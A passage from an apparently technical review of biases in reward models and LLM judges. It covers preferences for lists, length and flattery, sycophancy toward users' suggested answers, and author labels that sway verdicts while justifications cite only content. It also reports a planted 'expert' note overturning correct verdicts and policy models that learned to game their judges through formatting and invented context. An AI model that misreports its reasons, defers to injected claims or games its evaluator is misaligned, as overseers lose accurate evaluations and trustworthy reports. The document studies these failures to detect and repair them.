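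The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, and it caused the least disagreement with people. But the models and the people both chose the list nearly every time, so they would have disagreed only a little more if their choices had been unrelated. The low disagreement is therefore little evidence of whether the models can tell when a list is helpful.

The reward models don't avoid jargon as strongly as people do. They chose it slightly less than half the time, which would look neutral on its own, but people chose it only a fifth of the time. The models' choices on these pairs matched people's no better than unrelated choices would have.

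The LLM judges were far more susceptible to flattery than the reward models. They chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed most from people on length and vagueness. Part of the preference for flattering answers may be for the positions they take rather than for the flattery itself. GPT-4o's instructions for these rewrites included validating the user's perspective, which may change an answer's position on a disputed question.

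The vagueness pairs have a similar problem. One question asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discusses particular kinds of model and how to train them. The vague one has points with labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Technological Approaches", and says little about any of them. People preferred the specific answer, but the evaluators preferred the vague one. The vague answer also looks like a list, and it covers more topics, as the rewriting instructions required. Some of the evaluators' apparent preference for vagueness could therefore be a preference for lists or broad coverage.

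### How the training data contribute

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the verdicts with how much more of the cue one answer had than the other. They measured length in tokens and structure by whether the answer contained a list. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's preferences and −0.12 for people's. The model tended to choose the answer with more of the cue, while people tended slightly to avoid it. These averages include lists, which both prefer, so people's correlation for at least one other cue must be more negative than −0.12.

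They then looked for the cues in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

Small imbalances like these can produce large preferences in a test. As with length, a reward model that detects no other difference between the answers would learn to score answers with lists only 0.64 points higher, and answers with jargon only 0.18 points higher. But when a test pair differs only in jargon, even 0.18 points decides the verdict every time, so a 54% preference in the data could become a 100% preference in the test.

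This mechanism can explain the preference for lists, but not the results for jargon, which the reward models chose less than half the time. It also can't explain why the reward models favored vagueness, length and agreement more than people did, because the correlation between each of these cues and the preferred answer was about the same in the training data as in the human votes on the test pairs. The reward models might have inherited the tendency from the language models they were built on, or they may be responding to other changes in the rewrites.

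### When the user suggests an answer

Fein and colleagues tested whether agreement with the user can outweigh correctness. They added a suggested answer to the user's question in the four multiple-choice datasets from their hedging experiment. They left the answers to be scored unchanged, which avoids the side effects of rewriting them.

An evaluator that doesn't know the answer may have good reason to defer to the user. The test therefore included only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. On these questions, an ideal evaluator would always endorse a right suggestion and never a wrong one.

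The table gives the rates and the weights of substance and agreement in the log-odds model. A right suggestion makes an aligned pair and a wrong one makes a conflict pair, so the substance weight is half the sum of the two log-odds and the agreement weight is half their difference. This assumes that a reward model chose the right answer whenever it rejected the wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Endorses wrong suggestion | Endorses right suggestion | Weight of substance | Weight of agreement |
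| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 2.16 | 0.99 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 2.59 | 2.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 1.47 | 0.66 |

In the column for right suggestions, the DeBERTa model chose the right answer only 60.2% of the time, even though every model had already answered all of these questions correctly before the user suggested anything. This is probably because a model that mostly guesses will get some questions right by luck, and adding any text to the prompt can change its guess. Some of the endorsements of wrong suggestions must have the same cause.

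The weights help to distinguish a preference for agreement from instability. The DeBERTa model endorsed the most wrong suggestions but gave agreement the least weight. It could barely tell the answers apart, so even a slight preference for agreement was enough to change its choice. The Allen Institute's model is the clearest case of sycophancy. It nearly always chooses the right answer when the user suggests it, but it still chooses a wrong answer more than half the time when the user suggests that instead. A weight of 2.93 means that a suggestion multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by about 19.

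A user's suggestion could reasonably change a reward model's verdict if the model's scores for two options are nearly equal and users are usually right. The filter removes the questions that a model gets wrong without a suggestion, but keeps those it gets right by a small margin. Sorting the questions by the gap between the top two scores would show how much this matters. Close scores seem unlikely to justify the behavior of the Allen Institute's model, whose verdicts changed on most of the questions.

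The experiment covered only reward models. The high rates of flattery among LLM judges were measured on opinion questions, so they don't show whether a judge would also follow a user's wrong claim about a fact.

### The right words in a wrong answer

Teachers have long worried that automated graders reward keywords, the terms that a right answer would normally contain, and some older systems do. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a medical exam grader that gives each answer the mark a person gave to the most similar earlier answer. It was almost perfect on real students' answers, but it accepted 6 to 19% of invented wrong answers that used the question's own terms or summarised the case, and 43.5% of those that mixed right and wrong diagnoses.

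They also gave GPT-4 a hundred answers of each type, and it accepted between 1% and 11% of them, depending on the type. It wrongly accepted about 6% of the incorrect answers from real exams. GPT-4 was therefore not much more likely to accept the keyword-laden answers than ordinary wrong ones.

Real students' answers provide a more natural test. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models score 996 answers to science questions from 0 to 4. Experts had already sorted the answers into five categories, and these are the averages over the three graders:

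| Experts' category | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 3.08 |
| Partially correct | 2.48 |
| Irrelevant | 1.57 |
| Contradictory | 1.27 |
| Outside the subject | 0.72 |

A contradictory answer can use all the right terms and still get the relation between them backwards. The graders scored these answers lower than irrelevant ones, which suggests that they weren't mainly rewarding vocabulary. This evidence is indirect, because Zhao and Li didn't report how many expected words each category contained. The graders scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 87 to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 74% for counting the words shared with a reference answer. The instructions told the graders to score contradictions and the accuracy of relations separately, so a grader with a less specific prompt may do worse.

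Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, added keywords directly to answers about workplace and study situations to test their own company's scorer, which uses GPT-5 models to look for relevant behaviour. Adding a sentence that named the skill under assessment, such as collaboration, changed the average score by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and restating the situation changed it by 0.01. A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average from 3.11 to 3.28. Some credit for that phrase may be fair, since it at least describes how the student would behave, but Walsh and Ivan didn't check whether human markers would give any.

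Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, found that LLMs comparing an answer with a reference answer mostly resisted low-effort manipulation. The LLMs resisted it better when they marked answers right or wrong than when they gave partial credit, perhaps because a single correct term can earn a point out of five without making the whole answer correct.

Sometimes the marking criteria themselves reward keywords. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90% of the items in a rubric, a checklist for grading answers, rewarded content for being present, while only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Some items check only whether the response discusses a topic, such as the treatment options for a disease. With training, answers went from satisfying 35.0% of these items to 58.4%, but only from 36.2% to 39.1% of the items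 that check correctness. A better judge wouldn't solve this problem, because a judge that ticks "discusses treatment options" for an answer with bad medical advice has applied the rubric correctly.

Judges can also check only whether a required feature is present when the criterion demands more. In a case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required a programmer to combine similar software tests into one test with varying inputs. GPT-5.4 found that some tests had this form and passed the work, overlooking the repetitive tests that remained.

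### The right answer in other words

The opposite conflict is a correct answer without the expected vocabulary. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 explanations by ninth-grade students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut in space can't hear a colleague shout, but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. An expert scored the physics from 0 to 2 and, separately, the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4. Spelling didn't count.

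Eleven automated scorers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, then scored the physics alone. All of them were more likely to underrate an explanation if its language was weaker, though the effect wasn't always statistically significant. Each point lost on language multiplied the odds of underrating by 1.3 to 3.9. A scorer that underrates 10% of explanations at one level of language would therefore underrate 13 to 30% of those one point lower. Good language didn't make the scorers overrate explanations as consistently.

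The language score covers both precise scientific vocabulary and how clearly the sentences connect ideas, so we can't tell from this study whether missing terms or confusing sentences caused the lower scores. Nobody edited the explanations either, so other differences between strong and weak writers could also have affected the scores.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, found a related pattern with 17 small open models. They estimated how hard each student's answer was to grade by looking at which models graded it correctly. Answers that shared fewer words with the reference answer tended to be harder to grade, but the correlations were weak (−0.20 and −0.16 on two datasets) and pooled right and wrong answers. Answer length made almost no difference. Answers unlike those of other students were also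 harder to grade, so unusual ideas may be as much of an obstacle as unusual words.

Rewriting the answers should give a clearer result, but in the main attempt some edits changed more than the wording. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, altered students' answers in several ways before Qwen 2.5-72B graded them. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the grader's reliability more than any other change, including typing errors. But in the two rejected answers they examined, the replacement had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. Paraphrasing, which also changes the words, had a negligible or slightly positive effect. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the grader doesn't depend much on particular terms.

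Stronger models still make individual errors of this kind. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes an answer that explained a filter for copied code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer because it never explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an LLM grader sometimes gave lower marks to proofs that took a very different approach from the instructor's. It also often required students to spell out steps that the course allowed them to skip. Neither paper reports how often a judge rejects a fully correct answer for its wording.

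### How good is the human baseline?

Human votes changed the interpretation of nearly every result from Bharadwaj and colleagues, but a majority of three people isn't always a reliable standard.

The published agreement rates count a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as 2/3, so readers can calculate how many votes were unanimous. The figures leave out ties and pairs where all three votes differed.

| Cue | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous |
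| --- | --- | --- |
| List structure | 95 | 40 (42%) |
| Jargon | 91 | 29 (32%) |
| Length | 89 | 14 (16%) |
| Agreement | 85 | 19 (22%) |
| Vagueness | 98 | 56 (57%) |

Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, or slightly less if some of them could vote for a tie. The readers were unanimous no more often than that on length and agreement. The majority vote in any single pair may therefore depend more on who happened to vote than on the answers.

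Noise of this kind raises the disagreement rate even for a good evaluator. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of preferring the shorter answer in every pair. The majority of three readers will then prefer it in 65% of pairs, which is close to the observed rate. An evaluator that always chose the shorter answer would match readers' general preference but still disagree with the majority on 35% of pairs. For these two cues, comparing how often people and evaluators choose the answer with the cue is safer than counting the pairs on which they disagree. That comparison still counts against the reward models on length and the LLM judges on flattery.

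The choice of voters also matters. The jargon was meant to suit technically proficient readers, but crowd workers judged it. Specialists might have liked it better. The questions in the vagueness test required expertise, so three of the researchers voted themselves. They agreed more often than any other group, but they knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague version. In the flattery test, crowd workers read compliments addressed to someone else. A person who had asked the question might have enjoyed them more, so the 50% may not describe real users.

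People can also share the evaluator's bias. Earlier research cited by Feser and Tschisgale found that science teachers let the quality of students' language influence their marks for content. If Feser and Tschisgale had compared the automated scorers with ordinary teachers' marks, they might have missed much of the bias. They could detect it because their expert scored the physics without regard to the language, and a second expert who did the same on about a third of the explanations agreed closely.

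The human vote is therefore most useful for matters of taste, such as whether a list makes an answer easier to read. When a question has a known answer, as in Fein and colleagues' agreement test, an evaluator that endorses a wrong suggestion is wrong even if most people would endorse it too.

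## Do labels about the author change the verdict, and does the judge say so?

LLM judges often change their verdict on an identical answer when a label describes it as recent, or its author as human or educated. Their written justifications seldom mention the label. Judges from 2026 still respond to labels, though in the newest ones tested the average effect is a small fraction of a point on a ten-point scale. The effect is much larger for some texts.

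### Swapping the labels

A label is the cleanest cue to test because the experimenter can change it without rewriting the answers. The experimenter labels the first answer as new and the second as old, records the verdict, then swaps the labels and asks the judge again. If one answer is better, one version is an aligned pair and the other is a conflict pair, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which is which. The answers stay in the same order, so a constant preference for one position can't explain a change of verdict.

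Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used this design with six families of labels:

| Family | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Source | human, human expert, LLM, unknown |
| Date | 1950, 2025 |
| Author's age | old, young |
| Author's gender | male, female |
| Author's ethnicity | Black, White |
| Author's education | educated, uneducated |

Each label was an invented sentence, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each judge gave its choice and then a brief reason.

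The researchers define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but they report net differences, as in their earlier study, *The Silent Judge*. There, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The net difference is 30 points, so at least 30 verdicts changed. In log-odds, the label has a weight of about 0.63, close to the weight GPT-4o gave a hedge in EMBER.

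### How far the verdicts moved

The table gives the results for stories. A shift is the number of points by which the label moved verdicts towards the 2025 story, the human's story (over the LLM's) or the educated author's story. "Named" is the percentage of justifications that mention the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Named | Source: shift | Named | Education: shift | Named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
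| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Across all the labels, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for ELI5 answers. But at least five of the six judges gave dates more weight for ELI5 answers than for stories, perhaps because an explanation from 1950 could be out of date.

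Among the source labels, "expert" had the strongest effect. On ELI5, it moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points compared with "unknown", while "human" moved them by 7. The judges also favoured older authors, usually by 7 to 29 points.

Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and the shifts for ethnicity were also small and mixed. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively neutral on both. But a net shift near zero could also mean that a label helped some answers and hurt about as many others.

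### What the justifications mentioned

The mention rates can be compared with how often a fully open judge would have to name the label. When changing the labels flips a verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts differs from the one the judge would have given without labels. If the judge named the label only when justifying the verdicts it changed, the percentage of justifications naming it would be half the percentage of verdicts that flipped. A fully open judge whose verdicts shifted by 30 points would therefore name the label in at least 15% of its justifications.

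GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its justifications on ELI5. *The Silent Judge* reports that those justifications cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. So in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, GPT-4o defended first one answer and then the other by citing their content, which hadn't changed. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates either, though it would have needed to in about 35% of its justifications. Qwen3 named the education label in 13% of its justifications, about a third of the 37% required.

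Some judges mention the label on factual questions. On ELI5, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and the author's education in 58%, while Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% and 76%. For dates, these rates are well above the minimum needed to account for the judges' shifts of 37 and 32 points, but an average can't show whether a judge mentioned the date in the cases where it changed the verdict. On stories, the same two judges mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of justifications. Whether a judge mentions the label therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the judge, and mentioning it didn't stop either judge from following it.

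A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdict. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their ELI5 justifications, with net shifts of 0 and −3 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how often two chat models acknowledged biasing cues in mathematics problems. It cautions that a mention doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer.

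*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A judge's justification might likewise be true but incomplete. For example, the chosen answer may really have been clearer, and the label may only have decided a close call. Even so, a developer can't tell from the justification whether the label affected the verdict.

Counting mentions is error-prone too. The same paper compared an automatic classifier with human annotations of 100 cases. The classifier was right in 80% of them, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. A classifier based on GPT-4o did better: it was right in 87% of cases, and 80% of the mentions it reported were real.

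### Judges from 2026

Most of those judges are now old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see whether a judge gives higher scores to work labeled as its own. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, which kept writing style out of the test. The judges then rated these selections from 1 to 7, with each selection labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model".

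All ten gave higher ratings under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points. Whether the label was true made no detectable difference. In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues also collected ratings without labels, so they could tell whether one label raised the score or the other lowered it. Swapping the two labels can't show this on its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its ratings by 0.30 for work labeled as its own and lowered them by 0.34 for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

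Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested even newer judges with file names, a label that a real system might pass on by accident. He had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The file name was neutral, named a person as the source, or named a chatbot as the source. Each judge scored every combination of text and file name 152 times.

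When a file was named after a chatbot rather than given a neutral name or "Sergey", GPT-6.1 Sol scored it 0.09 points lower on average, Gemini 4 Argon scored it 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.12 higher. Some effects on individual texts were larger than these averages. Sonnet's average score for one text varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the file name, nearly half the gap between the texts it rated highest and lowest. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under the name "Claude" than under rival chatbots' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower.

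In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, all three judges scored texts attributed to chatbots 0.11 to 0.13 points below texts attributed to humans. An effect of that size would rarely matter except in a close decision. But a developer who checked only the average could miss a label that changes the outcome for particular texts. Popov asked the judges only for a number, so his results don't show whether they would have mentioned the label.

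### When the label comes with a verdict

A stronger kind of label gives the judge someone else's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that can check an AI agent's work with tools, for example by querying the database the agent was supposed to update. They recorded the judge's verdict, then added a note in which a "domain expert" confidently gave the opposite verdict. The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

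They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a fixed list to mark the errors in failed runs, with a note that claimed the run contained certain errors. The note had the most effect when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from an earlier LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. In this setting, the source mainly changed how much weight the judge gave to the claim.

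Some of these judges openly deferred to the expert. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had correctly added all 200 customer records to a database. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but marked the run as a failure, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

In another case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files, then called some of their new locations debatable and marked that requirement as unmet. Someone who read only the second justification would probably think the judge had read the task strictly. The judge's working can reveal more than its justification. In 67% of the correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 reversed, and 75% of those that Opus 4.7 reversed, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note.

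### Where the cue appears in the input

Where a cue appears also affects whether a model discloses it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested 15 open-weight reasoning models on 5,000 prompts that reveal a user's preference. The models answered questions rather than judging answers. In one prompt, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative.

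The cue appeared, with the same wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either an explicit summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The analysis covered only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

Let $F$ be the share of answers that follow the preference, and $V$ the share of *those* answers for which the reasoning states a decision to tailor the response. The share that follow the preference without saying so is

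$$U = F(1-V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and this is stated in the reasoning for 60% of them, $U$ is 20%. Merely mentioning the preference doesn't count, so this test is stricter than the mention rate for judges.

On average across the models, 43 to 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the type of cue. All 15 models stated their decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it more often when the cue was explicit. Silent adoption, $U$, was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools.

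Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this last gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed because the models silently adopted cues in the user's message more often. Only the two GPT-OSS models silently adopted cues less often under all conditions when they reasoned for longer.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna try to detect which answers had followed the preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Showing it the model's reasoning as well as the answer improved the score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

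Labels also reach judges by different routes, such as the developer's prompt or a record that the judge looks up with a tool. If judges behave like these models, their reasoning will be least likely to disclose labels that come from tools. This is still a prediction, and the two settings differ. Following a user's preference can be helpful, but a judge should normally ignore who wrote an answer. A brief justification after a verdict is also different from a long chain of reasoning before an answer.

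### Why behaviour is better evidence

A justification that cites accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy decided the verdict. GPT-4o's justifications cited the content of the answers whether or not the label had changed its choice, so they hardly help to tell the two cases apart. A justification that mentions the label is more informative, but the ethnicity results show that even this doesn't prove that the judge relied on it.

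The direct test is to swap the author labels and see whether the verdict changes. A careful version adds a run without labels to the usual placebo and repeat runs, and counts how many verdicts flip in each direction. This test needs no access to the model's internals, unlike searching its activations for the cue.

A justification may be more useful if the judge has to write it before choosing. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two equivalent summaries, one labeled as an LLM's and the other as a traditional program's. The judges first saw false labels and then learned the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. When they first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed only 5 to 22%.

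The improvement may be smaller than it looks. With the labels hidden, judges that wrote notes first called 82 to 94% of the pairs a tie, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. Much of the benefit could therefore come from letting judges call equivalent summaries a tie, which leaves fewer preferences for a label to reverse.

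## Do the results predict what training will do, and can a cue be removed?

A policy model sometimes learns to exploit the same cue that sways an evaluator in a static test, which uses a fixed set of answers. But such tests can't yet predict which cue, if any, a policy model will exploit during training. Developers can reduce an evaluator's reliance on a cue, but most repairs don't make it better at judging substance. In one experiment, penalising length also made the policy model overconfident and less accurate.

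### From test scores to trained models

Liu and colleagues checked whether RM-Bench scores predict training results. They used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on up to 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and four policy models trained against them with the same data and settings.

The first comparison used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that scores policy models with and without a correction for length and Markdown. The difference between the two scores measures how much style affects a model's score. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat had produced policy models whose scores depended less on style. This is the most direct evidence that results on conflict pairs carry over to training, but it is based on only four models.

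The RM-Bench paper then compared RM-Bench scores with the policy models' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench. Those p-values are consistent with 12 data points, as four models and three kinds of task would give. With 12 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so the data can't show that RM-Bench is the better predictor. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because three results from one reward model aren't independent.

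For one reward model, FsfairX, we can compare preferences for particular cues with the effects of training. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX strongly favoured bold text and disfavoured exclamation marks. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer the best ones. On test questions, the average number of bold markers per answer rose from 14.8 to 18.6, and exclamation marks fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Both changes are in the direction the static test predicts. But the evidence is weak, because training with two other reward models also increased bold text, and exclamation marks were rare to begin with.

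In the same study, overall accuracy predicted training results poorly. A reward model with 70 billion parameters had the highest scores on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. But Llama 3 8B did no better when trained on the top scorer's preferences (a 49.6% win rate) than when trained on those of FsfairX (49.7%).

### A policy model that won over its judge

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes a case that arose by accident in a set of 16 training runs. In 12 of them, GPT-4o supplied at least part of the reward by comparing the model's answers to HotpotQA questions with reference answers. In one of the 12, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA questions alone. After about 400 steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to 95%.

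Su then used a fixed sample of 150 questions for a cleaner measurement:

| Model | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contains the reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The model had become no better at answering, but its answers now had headings, bullet points, bold text and often an invented section called "Key context". Five repeat gradings all gave between 32% and 34%, so the judge's verdicts weren't random errors.

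To test the effect of layout, Su had GPT-4o add structure to the models' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, so the judge had this weakness before any training, and a static test on ordinary answers could have found it. On HotpotQA, the added structure lowered the trained model's score from 50.7% to 46.7%, perhaps because the model's own layout already suited the judge better. But on SimpleQA it raised the trained model's score by 10 points, so the model hadn't fully exploited the judge's preference there.

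The reformatting may have changed more than layout. GPT-4o can answer some of the questions itself, and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer. The invented context is also content rather than formatting, so the trained model may have misled the judge in more than one way.

A static test would not have predicted which run went wrong, because the other 11 runs used the same judge and showed no such jump. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that the policy model already shows sometimes, so chance and the starting model both matter. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. That is limited evidence that the new prompt is safer, because the problem was rare with the old one too. Repeating the reformatting test with the new prompt would be a better check.

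### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the standard. They then compared the judges by using them to train policy models.

After this training, the judges' scores agreed about equally well with the standard. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned reached 89.3. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason reached 87.8, or 89.7 when given grading criteria written for each question.

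The training results were very different. Policy models trained with judges that didn't reason earned ever higher scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This also happened with the judge that scored 89.7. Policy models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read one such model's answers, they found it had learned to manipulate the judges instead of doing the task. Its answers also did well on a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

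Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore did little to predict how well a judge would hold up in training. The study didn't include a cue-conflict test, which might have predicted more. But an ordinary test of length or layout would not have covered the manipulation this policy model learned. Checking the policy model with a second, stronger judge didn't expose the problem either.

### Retraining on flipped pairs

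The most obvious way to correct a model's reliance on a cue is to train it on examples in which the cue is misleading. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference labels. They then trained their reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

Averaged over the five cues, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less often, so pushing them further from these cues overcorrected. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so the gains and losses would not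 have shown up on that benchmark.

The Bradley-Terry loss explains why flipped pairs can overcorrect. They are all conflict pairs, and with $a$ for the weight of substance and $b$ for the cue weight, the loss on each is

$$-\log\sigma(a-b)$$

This keeps falling as $b$ drops below zero, so the flipped pairs reward a penalty for the cue, and only the other training data hold it back. BERT made a similar mistake when its extra training data included passive sentences only where the right answer was "no". One remedy is to add an aligned pair for every conflict pair, which makes the combined loss

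$$-\log\sigma(a-b)-\log\sigma(a+b)$$

For any fixed $a$, this is smallest at $b=0$, which is the right target if the cue should carry no weight. People often prefer lists, so for that cue the mixture should contain more aligned pairs than conflict pairs.

He and colleagues partly automate the method with their system for guessing which features raise a reward model's scores. They filter out the features that concern real quality and add the rest to rejected answers. This can catch cues that nobody thought to test, but it risks the same overcorrection because the cue is again always in the rejected answer.

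### Why conflict scores rise while aligned scores fall

In the log-odds model, a repair that only weakens a cue lowers accuracy on aligned pairs as it raises accuracy on conflict pairs.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Accuracy is then 88% on aligned pairs, 73% on neutral pairs and 50% on conflict pairs. If a repair reduces $b$ to 0, all three become 73%. The evaluator loses 15 points on aligned pairs, which came from the cue, and gains 23 on conflict pairs. Its average accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, even though it judges substance no better.

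Three repairs show how this works on RM-Bench. The first, *length regression*, estimates the part of a reward model's score that length can explain and subtracts it. Shinoda and colleagues compared it with their own repair, which finds the neurons (single units of the network) whose activity most closely tracks length, paragraphs, bold text and two other cues. It then holds those neurons at their median values.

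Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They estimated how each of 74,508 preference pairs affected the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard, then reweighted the pairs to make Easy worse and Hard better. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight of substance, $a$ | Cue weight, $b$ |
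| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| with length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 1.05 | −0.50 |
| with neurons held fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| with length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| with neurons held fixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
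| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| with reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

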